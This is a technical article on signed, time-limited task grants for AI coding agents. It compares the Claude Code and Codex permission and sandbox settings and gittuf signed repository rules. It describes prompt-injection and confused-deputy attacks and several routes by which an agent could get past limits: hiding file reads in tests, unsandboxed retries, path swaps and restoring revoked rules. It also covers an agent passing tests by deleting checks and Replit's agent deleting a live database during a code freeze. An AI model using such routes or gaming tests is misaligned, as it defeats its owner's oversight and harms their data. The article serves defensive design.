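# Owner-signed task authorizations for AI agents: specifying the files, the task and the time window

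## What a task authorization is, and the basic ideas behind it

A task authorization, or grant for short, is a signed, machine-checkable document in which the owner of some computer resources lets a particular AI agent do a particular job, on particular files, for a limited time. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that pursues a goal by using tools to read files, run commands and call other services, choosing each next step based on the results. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe a grant as a part of the user's authority that the user delegates to an agent under stated conditions and within the organization's policy. They distinguish this from an approval, which is a person's explicit consent to one sensitive operation or to a widening of the grant.

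Suppose Ana owns a code repository whose billing tests are failing, and she wants an agent to repair them. In plain words, her grant runs as follows. Between 09:00 and 12:00 UTC on 7 December 2026, this agent may read the billing source code and the billing tests, change the tests but not the source, and run the billing tests. It gets no network access and may not pass its permission on. A program needs the same content as fields:

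| Field | Ana's grant |
|---|---|
| Owner | Ana |
| Agent | The one repair agent she names |
| Operations | Read; write; run only `pytest tests/billing`; no network access |
| File set | Read `src/billing/**` and `tests/billing/**`; write only `tests/billing/**` |
| Task | Repair the failing billing tests |
| Time window | 09:00 to 12:00 UTC, 7 December 2026 |
| Onward delegation | None |

The double asterisk stands for everything below a folder, at any depth. `pytest` is a common program for running tests written in Python.

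A machine can check most of these rows by simple comparison, such as matching a path against a pattern or a time against a window. It can't check the task row this way. If an agent makes the tests pass by deleting the failing checks from the test files, it has still complied with every other row, and the paths and timestamps don't show whether it repaired anything.

Limits of this kind are older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a user who wants a file to be accessible only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. The standard sharing controls of the time could not express that limit, so the user had to write a program to guard the file.

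### Why an agent needs a narrower grant than a person or a script

The governing principle is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They also advised designers to start from no access and list what they permit. That way, an accidental omission causes a refusal, which people notice quickly, rather than unwanted access, which they may not notice. Ana's grant follows this advice. It doesn't list the folder that holds her deployment keys, so the agent gets no access to it.

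Organizations routinely break the principle for their staff. Ana's colleagues can probably change the whole repository, and this works tolerably well because they know what the job is for, work at human speed and are accountable for the result. A nightly backup script may also have broad access, but someone can read the steps in its code before it runs.

In conventional distributed systems, as Zhou and Zhang explain, the code fixes in advance which component calls which and keeps the control logic separate from untrusted data. An agent offers neither assurance, because it chooses its sequence of actions as it runs, based on text that mixes instructions with whatever it has just read. The owner therefore grants authority before anyone knows what steps the agent will take with it.

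In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post that draws on the replies, warns that agents "can unpredictably seek, probe, and execute multiple paths" to a goal, far faster than people can, and that if an agent has broad access, one of those paths may end in a deleted dataset or codebase.

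Least privilege assumes that someone knows what the job requires. For an agent, that depends on how it goes about the job. Zhou and Zhang put this in a short formula. Let g be the goal, Π_q(g) the set of plans that reach the goal at quality q or better, A(π) the permissions that a plan π needs, and G the permissions in the current grant. The agent should look for a plan

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G,

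that is, an adequate plan whose needs all fall inside the grant. Three plans might turn Ana's tests green. The agent could correct out-of-date expected values in the test files, edit the billing source, or download a newer version of some library. Only the plan that stays in the test files satisfies the condition. If the real fault lies in the source code, no honest plan does, and the agent should come back to Ana with a proposed extension, a more modest result or a question.

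If a system first lets the agent choose a plan and then trims its permissions to exactly what that plan uses, the agent may still hold far more permissions than the task requires. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant has to write a report from approved records. It can process them locally, or it can fetch a broader dataset and send it to a hosted analysis service. The hosted plan may need every permission it uses, but the local plan does the same job and discloses less data.

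An agent needs some access even to look for a modest plan, since it cannot tell what is wrong with a test it isn't allowed to read. Zhou and Zhang suggest staged authorization: a limited grant for exploration, and a separate request if the work needs more. At nine o'clock, Ana could allow only reading, then add writing once she has seen a plan. This is safer, but it takes more of her attention, and people who face too many requests stop reading them.

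Unplanned steps would be a problem even if an agent read only its owner's instructions, but it also reads text that other people wrote. Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or tool result that causes an agent to follow instructions its user did not give. For example, an outside contributor might have left a comment in the billing source code telling AI tools to copy customer records into a test file. The model receives that comment and Ana's request as the same kind of text.

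*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a way around authorization and not purely as a weakness of the model. The comment's author has no rights over Ana's files, but the agent does, and the author uses the comment to get the agent to exercise those rights. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone without authority induces to use its own authority on their behalf. On the paper's account, a file or mailbox is therefore both a target that needs protection and a source of untrusted instructions.

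Zhou and Zhang hold that such text may inform a decision but carries no authority to change permissions. For example, a grant might let an agent send a report to a partner firm's contact. If a trusted directory gives the contact's name as Alice, that settles a choice the grant left open. If a document the agent retrieves contains an instruction to copy in Bob as well, following it would widen the grant, which only someone with authority over the grant can do. This distinction is clear in principle but hard to enforce inside a model that may act on either text. A narrow grant helps because it does not depend on the model getting this right. If an outside program enforces Ana's limits, a hijacked agent can ruin the billing tests, but it cannot open the deployment keys or send anything over the network.

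### The access matrix, and two ways of storing it

Computer scientists have a standard picture of who may do what. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, set it out as a table with a row for each domain, meaning a context in which programs run with certain powers, and a column for each object that needs protection. Each cell holds the kinds of access that the row has to the column. Here is a small access matrix for Ana's repository, with a contractor named Ben added:

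| | `src/billing/invoice.py` | `tests/billing/test_invoice.py` | `deploy/keys.env` |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | read, write | read, write | read, write |
| **Repair agent** | read | read, write | none |
| **Ben** | read | read | none |

In a real system most cells are empty, so storing the whole table would be wasteful. One alternative is to store each column with its file. The test file then has the list "Ana: read, write; repair agent: read, write; Ben: read". This is an access-control list (ACL), a record of who may do what to a resource, kept with that resource. When a request arrives, the system identifies the requester and looks for that name on the list.

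The other way is to split the table into rows and keep each row with its actor. The repair agent then holds two entries, one for reading the source file and one for reading and writing the test file. Each entry is a capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder compared it to a ticket, which the system examines without looking up a name. Some papers swap the table's rows and columns. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) puts resources in the rows, so its "column view" is the capability view.

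Both forms hold the same information at any one moment, so many people have thought them interchangeable. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, objects that the matrix shows permissions only at a single moment. It omits the rules for changing its cells, which differ between ACL systems and capability systems.

Lampson proposed rules for who may change the matrix. They matter for Ana's grant too, because it fills in the agent's row at nine and should empty it at noon. A domain with "owner" access to an object may give anyone any kind of access to it. A domain without owner access may pass on a right it holds only if that right carries a mark called the copy flag. Lampson wanted the flag because a program still full of bugs might otherwise give access away wantonly. In Lampson's terms, Ana bans onward delegation by giving the agent rights without the copy flag.

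An agent usually has no row of its own. Miller and colleagues observe that, in practice, ACL systems assign running programs to broad categories such as user accounts, so a program that Ana starts has Ana's row. This kind of permission is called ambient authority. A program has it merely because of whose account it runs under, and doesn't name it when it acts. According to NIST, users commonly deploy agents by installing them locally and giving them the user's own credentials, which lets the agent impersonate the user and use all of the user's access.

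If Ana's agent runs under her login, it can already open the deployment keys, and it still can if a signed task grant omits them. The grant limits the agent only if some other mechanism first removes this ambient authority. NIST suggests a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container that limits what the agent can access.

### What a digital signature proves

A grant usually passes through several programs between the owner and the point of use, and one of them may be the agent itself. Anyone along the way could change 12:00 to 18:00. A digital signature makes such a change detectable. It works in four steps:

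1. Ana's software generates a pair of matching keys. She keeps the private key secret and lets anyone have the public key.
2. A hash function condenses the text of the grant into a short string called a digest. For practical purposes, any change to the text produces a different digest.
3. A signing algorithm combines the digest with Ana's private key. The result is the signature, which travels with the grant.
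4. The verifier, the program that checks requests against the grant, computes the digest again from the text it received. It then tests the signature against that digest and Ana's public key. If the text has changed, the test fails.

Only someone who holds the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it, as NIST explains in its standard for digital signatures. A valid signature therefore proves that a holder of the private key signed exactly this text.

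A valid signature does not prove that the key belongs to Ana. An attacker can generate a key pair, write "Ana" in the owner field and sign, and the signature will still verify. Someone has to vouch for the link between person and key. Subramanian and Sengupta write that the simplest way is for a trusted party to sign a statement of that link, and that managing without one is much harder. As alternatives, they look to public directories and internet domain names, which move the trust to whoever runs the directory or registers the domain.

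A signature also doesn't prove that Ana understood what she signed. If the file set had been `src/**` instead of `src/billing/**`, she would have given the agent access to all her source code, and the signature would still be valid. Saltzer and Schroeder explained half a century ago that users who must translate their aims into "a radically different specification language" will make errors. Frequent requests make the problem worse, and NIST warns of agents that ask so often that people click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving.

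A signature also does not prove that the signer had the right to make the grant. Ben could sign the same document with his own key. The text would be intact and the signer known, but the grant would be invalid because Ben is not the owner. Ana's right may also be limited, for example if her employer bars agents from billing code. The grant itself cannot settle these questions, so the verifier needs a separate, trustworthy record of who owns what and of any policy that overrides the owner.

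### Four questions about any scheme

Existing formats for task grants differ in what they can grant, who signs, who checks and when the check happens. A scheme can be strong on one of these and weak on another.

A format can grant only the permissions it has terms for. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, but then issues the agent a credential with a general permission to send mail. The mail service correctly accepts the credential and would deliver the summary to Bob. If a system turned Ana's grant into a credential for writing to the repository, the path patterns and the task would likewise be lost before any check took place.

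A signature records the decision of whoever signs. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the human user from the operator, the organization that configures the agent and supplies its credentials. An operator may forbid what a user asks for, or may expose tools that a particular user has no right to use. If the operator's server signs, the signature shows that the operator issued a permission, but we have to rely on the operator's records to tell whether Ana agreed to it.

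The third matter is who checks the agent's requests. Confirming the agent's identity is not enough, since a correctly identified agent can still ask for something outside its task. For each tool call, Surapani and colleagues want the system to establish whose authority the agent is using, for what task, through which chain of delegation and under which constraints. What a verifier can detect depends on where it runs. One that inspects tool calls would allow `pytest tests/billing` because the command matches the grant exactly. But the command runs whatever code is in the test files, which the agent may be allowed to write, so the agent could put a forbidden file read or network request inside a test. To stop that, a verifier has to run at the level where the operating system opens files and connections, and the purpose of the work is much harder to determine there.

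Saltzer and Schroeder describe both checking access beforehand and detecting misuse afterwards. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object before allowing it. They were wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. If Ana cancels her grant at 10:30, the system must also discard any approval it stored at 09:15. Under what they called compromise recording, the system lets the act happen and relies on a dependable record to reveal it afterwards. They noted that computer systems rarely used this approach because a clever attacker can undo both the damage and the record.

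Checking the record afterward also works better for some harms than others. Ana can restore a spoiled test file from the repository's history in a minute. If a deployment key leaks, she can learn from the record that she must replace it, and perhaps who took it, but she can't undo the leak.

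## Permission files in coding agents

Programmers already write limits of this kind for coding agents, in settings files that the agent program reads when it starts. The settings files for Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can confine an agent to a few folders of a repository. They have no field for the owner's signature or an expiry time, and they don't tie a permission to the task that required it.

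### Allow, ask and deny rules

A Claude Code rule names a tool and, in parentheses, what the tool may act on. Part of Ana's grant would look like this in her project's settings file:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Edit(/tests/billing/**)", "Bash(pytest tests/billing)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git commit *)"],
    "deny": ["Read(/deploy/**)"]
  }
}
```

The agent runs shell commands through the `Bash` tool. An allow rule lets a tool call run without a prompt, an ask rule makes Claude Code ask the user for approval, and a deny rule blocks the call. According to Anthropic's guide to permissions, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first match. A more specific rule gets no priority, so if Ana denies `Bash(git *)`, she can't permit `git status` with an allow rule.

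This makes it hard to start from no access and list the exceptions, as Saltzer and Schroeder advised. Ana can't deny the whole repository and then allow two folders, because the denial would override the allow rules. Claude Code prompts her before most actions that aren't on her allow list, or denies them if she has chosen `dontAsk` mode. But even without an allow rule, it can read any file in the folder where she started it and run built-in read-only commands, such as `cat` and `grep`, without asking, so the deployment folder needs its own deny rule.

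The verifier here is Claude Code, the ordinary program around the language model. A prompt injection can change the model's tool calls but not the rules. The weakness is that a `Bash` rule matches the text of a command, and the same program can often be started with different text. Claude Code splits compound commands, so permission for one command doesn't extend to another joined to it. Even so, Anthropic warns that a deny rule for a command "isn't a security boundary around the program".

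OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes Codex's sandbox, which limits what commands can technically do, from its approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask first. Separate rules files control which commands can run outside the sandbox, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. Each rule assigns a decision to commands that begin with particular words, such as `gh pr view`.

### Which settings file takes precedence

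Claude Code may find settings in several places. Anthropic's settings guide ranks them, from highest to lowest:

1. managed settings, which an organization deploys to its staff;
2. settings that the user passes on the command line for one session;
3. the user's personal file for this project;
4. the shared project file, which the team keeps in the repository;
5. the user's personal file for all projects.

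For a setting with a single value, Claude Code uses the value from the highest level that sets it, but it merges permission lists from all levels. Allow rules add up, and a deny rule at any level overrides an allow rule at any other. Suppose Ana's personal file already allows edits anywhere under her work folder. If she adds a project file whose only allow rule covers edits in `tests/billing`, the broader permission still applies. To limit edits to that folder, she would have to add deny rules or start the session without her personal file.

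The rule that denials take precedence has an exception. Users can install add-on programs called mods. On a machine with no managed settings and no company login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule blocks.

The shared project file raises a separate problem because a stranger may have written it. Claude Code applies the file's deny and ask rules at once, but holds back its allow rules until the user accepts a dialog that lists them. This prevents a downloaded repository from loosening the agent's limits unseen. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex loads a project's configuration only if the user trusts the project.

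### Writing tests and running them

Claude Code applies its file rules to its own file tools and to shell commands it recognizes, such as `cat`. The rules don't cover a Python script that opens files itself, so the agent could still hide a forbidden file read in a billing test. `pytest` runs the test under Ana's user account, and Claude Code doesn't check what the test does against its rules because none of it is a tool call.

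An agent that is allowed to write a program and run it is effectively allowed to run anything. The same goes for build scripts and for the commands that a package manager runs during installation. A test could also read the deployment keys by accident if it loads the wrong configuration module.

The limits therefore have to apply to the test process and every process it starts, which an operating system can enforce with a sandbox. According to Anthropic's sandboxing guide, Claude Code runs shell commands under Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux, and their child processes inherit the limits. Network traffic has to pass through a separate program that checks the destination. File limits and network limits depend on each other. When Anthropic introduced the feature, it explained that an agent with open network access could send out private keys, while one with open file access could escape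 the sandbox and gain network access.

Users have to configure Claude Code's sandbox carefully. It is off by default, and if it can't start, Claude Code normally runs commands without it. Once on, it lets commands write anywhere in the working folder and read almost the entire computer, including files with credentials. The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own file tools still follow the permission rules, and the local servers that give it extra tools run with the user's full access.

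By default, when the sandbox blocks a command, Claude Code may retry it outside the sandbox. It usually asks the user first, but not if an allow rule matches the command. Ana's rule for `pytest tests/billing` would therefore let blocked tests run outside the sandbox without a prompt. To prevent this, she has to set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false.

A sandbox also confines a process only while the process runs, and the files it wrote remain afterwards. OpenAI's *Permissions*, a guide to the file and network limits in Codex, advises users to treat changes to scripts and build steps as sensitive, since other people or tools may later execute them outside the sandbox. When Ana or her company's test server runs the repaired tests on the afternoon of 7 December, the agent's three hours will be over, but its code will run with ordinary access, which is more than the agent ever had. Someone should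 read the changes first, or the server should confine the tests as well. Claude Code's sandbox guards against the most direct form of this problem by blocking changes to the agent's own settings, shell startup files and the scripts that Git runs automatically, even inside a writable folder.

### Ana's grant as a Codex profile

Codex's permission profiles, which are still in beta, suit Ana's grant better than Claude Code's rules do. A profile can close the whole disk and then open particular folders, and the operating system enforces the result on every local command. Hers could read:

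```toml
default_permissions = "billing-tests"

[permissions.billing-tests]
description = "Repair the failing billing tests"

[permissions.billing-tests.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"

[permissions.billing-tests.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"src/billing" = "read"
"tests/billing" = "write"

[permissions.billing-tests.network]
enabled = false
```

`:root` is the whole disk, `:minimal` is the set of system files that common tools need, and `:workspace_roots` is the project folder. More specific entries override broader ones. Set against the fields of the original grant, the profile leaves several gaps:

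| Field | In the profile |
|---|---|
| Owner | No field and no signature |
| Agent | Any Codex session that loads the profile |
| Operations | Read, write and no network; no list of permitted commands |
| File set | Both folders |
| Task | A free-text description, which has no effect on the limits |
| Time window | No field |
| Onward delegation | No field; child processes share the limits |

The missing command list matters less than it seems to, because `pytest` would run whatever code the agent wrote anyway. The "write" permission is a bigger concern because in Codex it also covers creating, renaming and deleting files. Ana can't let the agent edit the billing tests without also letting it delete all of them.

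The nearest substitute for a time window is a session. Claude Code can take settings for one session only, and a user's approval of file edits lasts until the session ends. But a session may end at 09:20 or run past noon. If Ana answers "Yes, and don't ask again" to a shell command, Claude Code saves the permission for all later sessions in that repository. She can't set a permission to expire at a given time, but she can cancel a rule by hand, and the change takes effect at the agent's next tool call. New sandbox paths apply from the next command, so a test run that started at 11:59 keeps the old limits if she changes the paths at noon.

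Permissions that aren't tied to a task tend to become standing ones. An example configuration that OpenAI published from its own use of Codex makes the whole `~/development` folder writable. This is convenient for staff who keep all their work there, but the permission covers every project in the folder and any later job.

The missing signature matters most when someone else needs to rely on the grant. A profile takes effect because of where it is stored, so anyone who can write to Ana's configuration folder can change it, and an auditor who reads it later can't tell whether she approved it. Tools such as gittuf attach signatures to rules about repository files, but these two agents' permission files have no field for a signature.

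Managed settings fill only part of the gap. They let an organization impose limits that its staff can't remove. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes how Codex, for business customers, can download the administrator's requirements and keep a signed copy that expires. The signature protects the stored copy, and the expiry makes Codex fetch the policy again. The policy limits what Ana may permit but, unlike a task authorization, doesn't record that she permitted anything.

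In guidance from August 2026, the University of Vermont points out that a managed deny rule in Claude Code is absolute, but that users can widen the sandbox's managed read limits by adding their own entries. Anthropic provides a separate lock to prevent this, which the administrator has to switch on.

One newer feature of Claude Code comes closer to an expiring grant. In automatic mode, a command can include a list of the internet hosts it needs. If a second model approves the list, Claude Code lets only that command reach those hosts, and the access ends when the command finishes. The feature covers only network destinations, and a model approves the list instead of the owner.

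A correct profile may also have no effect. If any configuration file that Codex loads still contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, Codex normally uses that setting and ignores the profile. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* says that, as of April 2026, Codex could read almost any file on a computer, however Codex was configured. OpenAI's guide to profiles now describes read limits that the operating system enforces. Ana can check whether Codex can read files in `deploy/` by putting a harmless file there and asking the agent to print it with a shell command.

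### Getting the file set right

Ana's grant identifies files only by name, and the same name can lead to different files. In a Claude Code permission rule, the folder where `/deploy/**` starts depends on which settings file contains the rule. In the shared project file, it starts at the folder where Ana launched the session. In her personal file for all projects, it starts at `~/.claude`, so the same line would protect a folder that probably doesn't exist. An absolute path must begin with two slashes in a permission rule, but with one in the sandbox settings, which can be a few lines away in the same file.

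Wildcards can also cause mistakes. In a file rule, `*` stays within one folder and `**` crosses folders. In a `Bash` rule, `*` stands for any text, including spaces, so `Bash(pytest tests/billing *)` would also let the agent add the payroll tests to the end of the command. In Claude Code, `src/**` matches only the top-level `src` folder in an allow rule, but matches any folder of that name, at any depth, in a deny rule. The broader deny rule is safer, though a user might not expect it. Codex accepts patterns such as `**/*.env` for denials. On Linux, however, it may have to search for matching files before the sandbox starts. That search only goes as deep as the user sets, so a secret below that depth stays readable. For read and write permissions, OpenAI recommends exact paths or whole folders.

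A file set can also be too small. `pytest` loads shared setup code from files named `conftest.py`, and Ana's project may keep one in `tests/`, a level above the folder she granted. The billing code may also import a module from `src/common`. The tests could then fail under her profile for reasons unrelated to billing, and the agent might spend its three hours trying to fix the wrong problem. A trial run before nine o'clock would show which files the tests need.

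A symbolic link is a file that points to another file, so a link inside `tests/billing` may lead to the deployment keys. Claude Code checks both the path the agent asked for and the file it leads to. An allow rule applies only if both match, and a deny rule applies if either does. The editing and writing tools reject a path that is itself a link and direct the agent to the target.

Moving or renaming a file can change whether a grant covers it, even when no link is involved. If a colleague moves a file of customer records into `tests/billing/fixtures`, Ana's grant covers it although she never considered it. If someone moves a failing test out of the folder, the agent loses access to it. An owner could instead identify files by a hash of their contents, which matches the exact text wherever it is stored. This works for files the agent only reads, but a file it has to repair will no longer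 match its hash after the first edit.

Even a correct check can go out of date before the agent acts. Suppose the verifier resolves a path, finds that it leads to a permitted file and approves the request. If another process changes where the path leads before the program opens the file, the program will open a file that the verifier didn't approve. The gap may last only milliseconds, but an agent can start background processes that could change the path in that time.

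The remedy is to base the decision on the object instead of its name. Zhou and Zhang's survey describes a system called ZTAC that resolves which object a request will reach, decides whether to authorize the request, and then checks at the moment of use that the operation reaches the same object. Similarly, when one of Claude Code's file tools opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the location that passed the check. A program can go further by opening the file first, checking what it has opened, and then working only through that open file handle, which stays attached to the same file even if someone changes the name. For shell commands, the sandbox provides equivalent protection because the operating system applies its limits when the process tries to open something.

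### How often people approve

When the rules don't settle a request, both programs can ask the user. According to *How to Configure Claude Code Permissions*, a vendor's guide, Anthropic's engineers found that developers approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The guide says they do so "without careful review", but the approval rate alone doesn't show that, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

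Figures from Codex suggest that most requests are harmless. OpenAI has built a second agent that can review Codex's requests to go beyond its sandbox in place of the user. Claw Times, summarizing OpenAI's results, reports that this reviewer approved 99.1% of such requests. In one internal sample of 720 requests, it rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. The two approval rates come from different products and different kinds of request, so they can't be compared closely. Still, the Codex reviewer examined every request and approved nearly all of them, so a high approval rate is poor evidence of carelessness.

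At seven refusals in 720 requests, a person would read about a hundred for each one worth refusing, which shows why prompts wear people out. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for the reflexive clicking that NIST warned about. OpenAI also argues that a team of agents can't stop work every few minutes to wait for permission.

These figures support narrow approval in advance. Ana can think carefully about two folders at nine o'clock, and an unexpected prompt after that means something unusual has happened. If she allows access to the whole repository just to avoid interruptions, she has in effect approved everything in advance. "Yes, and don't ask again" is also approval in advance, but she gives it in the middle of a job, when she most wants the prompt to go away. Claude Code reduces this risk somewhat by offering that option only when the prompt can show everything the option would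 allow.

Unlike a permission file, OpenAI's automatic reviewer takes the task into account, because it weighs what the user intended. But it relies on a model's judgment, which can be wrong. Claw Times reports that in artificial tests the reviewer caught 99.3% of prompt injection attempts but only 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", so it still works within limits that somebody else has set.

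### When a credential reaches further than the task

File limits protect much less once an agent can use a password or token for a remote service, because the service will do whatever that credential permits. Ana avoids the problem by switching off the network, but many jobs need it. Claude Code's sandbox has no built-in list of credential files to protect, so users must name them. The sandbox can also mask a credential by giving the command a placeholder, while a program outside the sandbox inserts the real value into requests to approved hosts. Masking makes the credential harder to steal but doesn't reduce its permissions, which might include deleting a database.

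In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his application's live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no changes, but the freeze was an instruction to the model, and the agent still had access to the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on an application could no longer reach the live data.

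## Owner-signed rules for code repositories: gittuf and in-toto

Coding agents' permission files have no field for a signature, but gittuf and in-toto, two tools for protecting software projects, rely on signatures. gittuf adds rules to Git, the program most developers use to keep the history of their code. A repository's owners sign these rules, which state who may change which files. in-toto covers the steps from source code to finished package. The project's owner signs a plan of the steps, and whoever carries out a step signs a record of it. Both tools were designed for human developers and build machines, but they identify people and programs alike by their signing keys, so Ana can give her repair agent its own key and write rules for it.

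gittuf checks changes when developers exchange them, and in-toto checks the signed records at the end, so, unlike a sandbox, neither tool controls the agent while it works.

### Signed rules inside the repository

A commit in Git is a snapshot of the whole project, and a branch is a named pointer to the latest commit in one line of work. Developers usually share commits by pushing them to a forge, a hosting site such as GitHub. Git lets them sign commits but has no rules about who may change what, so the forge supplies and enforces those rules. In *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security*, Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues (2025) object that everyone then has to trust the forge. A single administrator can switch a rule off, push a forbidden change and switch the rule back on, and other developers have no independent way to check. In 2018 an attacker took over the Gentoo Linux project's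 GitHub organization, probably with an administrator's password, removed every developer's access and pushed malicious changes.

gittuf keeps the rules in the repository itself, with signatures that anyone who has a copy can check. Trust begins with a root file, which lists the owners' root keys and sets how many of them must sign. The paper's worked example has three root keys, and any two are enough to sign a new root file. The root file also names three keys for the primary rule file, of which two must sign. Newcomers have to get the first root keys through a separate channel, or trust the ones they find when they first connect.

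Each rule has a name, one or more patterns, a list of authorized keys and a threshold for how many of those keys must sign. One rule in the example gives Alice authority over `file:ios/*`, the folder for an iPhone app. She can delegate that authority by signing another rule file named after the rule, and she uses hers to add Dana and George. She can't delegate authority over the Android folder or override the rules above hers.

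Ana could use the same structure. In the paper's notation, without the signatures, her rules might read:

```
ruleFile: primary
keys: {Ana}
rules:
    protect-main:   {git:refs/heads/main}  -> (1, {Ana})
    protect-source: {file:src/*}           -> (1, {Ana})
    protect-deploy: {file:deploy/*}        -> (1, {Ana})
    billing-tests:  {file:tests/billing/*} -> (1, {Ana})

ruleFile: billing-tests
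keys: {Agent}
rules:
    repair-agent:   {file:tests/billing/*} -> (1, {Agent})
```

The number before each list of keys is the threshold. Ana signs the second file alone, so she can add or remove the agent without waiting for the other owners. The agent works on its own branch, and only Ana can update `main`.

According to gittuf's design document, rules only restrict, so any key may change a path that no rule covers. No rule above covers `tests/payroll`, so a change there by the agent would pass. Because access is open by default, Ana has to protect every folder she wants closed, including any that her colleagues add later.

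gittuf also keeps a log of changes, which it stores in the repository. When a developer pushes, gittuf adds an entry with the branch name, the new commit and a hash of the previous entry, and the developer's key signs it. The hashes chain the entries together, so if someone drops or reorders old ones, other developers' copies of gittuf will detect it. To check a push, gittuf finds the rules in force at that point in the log, works out which files changed and tests the signatures.

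If a push fails the check, any honest developer with push access can undo it. gittuf marks the bad entry as revoked and adds a new commit that restores the last valid files. It also revokes later pushes to the same branch, even valid ones, because they build on the bad one. Their authors then have to reapply them.

### Two signatures out of three

A rule that needs several signatures protects against one dishonest or hacked developer. Let K be the set of keys a rule authorizes, S the set of keys that validly signed a change, and t the threshold. The change satisfies the rule if

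|S ∩ K| ≥ t.

In the paper's example, the rule for the `main` branch lists Alice, Bob and Carol and has a threshold of two. Signatures from Alice and Bob meet the threshold, but signatures from Alice and Dana count as only one because Dana isn't on the list. A rule with n keys and a threshold of t withstands the theft of t − 1 keys and still works after the loss of n − t. The example rule therefore allows for one stolen key or one lost key. If it required all three signatures, it would withstand two thefts, but a single lost key would block every change.

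gittuf collects the second signature separately from the commit:

1. Alice prepares a change to `main`.
2. Bob reviews it and signs an approval. This contains the branch name, the commit that the branch points to now, and a hash of the complete set of files as it will stand after the change.
3. Alice pushes the change and signs the log entry.
4. Each verifier compares the resulting files with the hash that Bob signed, and counts two different authorized signers.

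If Alice adds a line after Bob's review, the hash no longer matches and his approval doesn't count. The approval includes the current commit to prevent replay. Otherwise, someone could reuse the approval months later to move `main` back to that state, which might undo a security fix.

Bob's approval is much narrower than Ana's grant, because it covers one exact set of files, while her grant covers any change within a folder. Ana can't sign such an approval at nine o'clock because the repair doesn't exist yet, but she could use one to accept the finished work. However, the threshold is a number of keys, not people, so if the agent runs under Ana's account and can read her private key, it can supply her signature as well as its own.

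### Replacing and withdrawing keys

If the owner who holds root key R3 leaves the project, the others write a new root file that lists R1, R2 and a new key, R4. At least two of the old keys must sign it, so R1 and R2 are enough, and R4's signature doesn't count yet. A verifier that trusts the first root file can check each later version's signatures in turn until it reaches the current one. But thieves who obtain two root keys can appoint their own owners in the same way.

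Ana removes the agent's key by signing a new version of the `billing-tests` file without it, and gittuf records the change in the log. Since gittuf checks each push against the rules in force at the time, the agent's work from 10:00 stays valid after she removes the key at noon, but any later push by the agent fails. This works well when a grant has ended as planned. If Ana removes the key because someone has hijacked the agent, she must also revoke the earlier pushes she no longer trusts, because their signatures still verify.

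gittuf goes by the order of log entries and not by the clock. A rule has no start or end time, so if Ana forgets to remove the key at noon, a push at 15:00 will pass.

A dishonest forge could also withhold the latest log entries so that other developers don't learn of the removal. Yelgundhalli and colleagues leave this "freeze attack" out of their analysis because developers also talk by email and chat and would soon notice. That reasoning applies less to an agent that learns everything about a project from its repository.

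Until version 0.14.0 of gittuf, anyone who could push to its log could restore a withdrawn permission by adding an entry that pointed to an older set of rules. OSV's *CVE-2026-44544* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, dates from 14 May and rates the problem as medium. According to a bug report to Debian from Salvatore, gittuf checked only that enough of the current root keys had signed the rules, which was also true of the older set. An agent has to push to the log to record its own work, so a hijacked agent might have restored the rules from before Ana removed its key. In late October 2026, Debian's testing release had version 0.15.0, but its stable release still had 0.9.0.

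### What gittuf costs and what it prevents

Yelgundhalli and colleagues measured gittuf on two large repositories, those of Git itself and of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. gittuf's extra data increased storage by between 0.70% and 3.62%. For Kubernetes they wrote 30 file rules, which covered just under 12,000 files, and registered more than 2,400 keys. The time to check a batch of pushes depended mostly on whether there were file rules:

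| Pushes checked | Git, no file rules | Kubernetes, no file rules | Kubernetes, with file rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 s | 1.0 s | 2.9 s |
| 100 | 0.7 s | 2.7 s | 47.1 s |
| 1,000 | 1.5 s | 22.1 s | 412.7 s |

Ana's grant depends on file rules, which are the slowest kind to check. Checking still took at most 0.59 seconds per push on average, which hardly matters to someone who fetches ten pushes at a time. But a new build server that has to check a thousand pushes would need almost seven minutes.

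The paper also considers seven past attacks on code repositories, including the Gentoo one, and concludes from gittuf's design, without an experiment, that it can protect against all of them. In all seven, someone changed code without permission, mostly by getting around the forge's controls. The selection left out thefts of code. A hijacked agent is a different problem because it signs with a key that the owner has authorized. gittuf would still reject the agent's changes to protected files outside `tests/billing`, but not a harmful change inside that directory.

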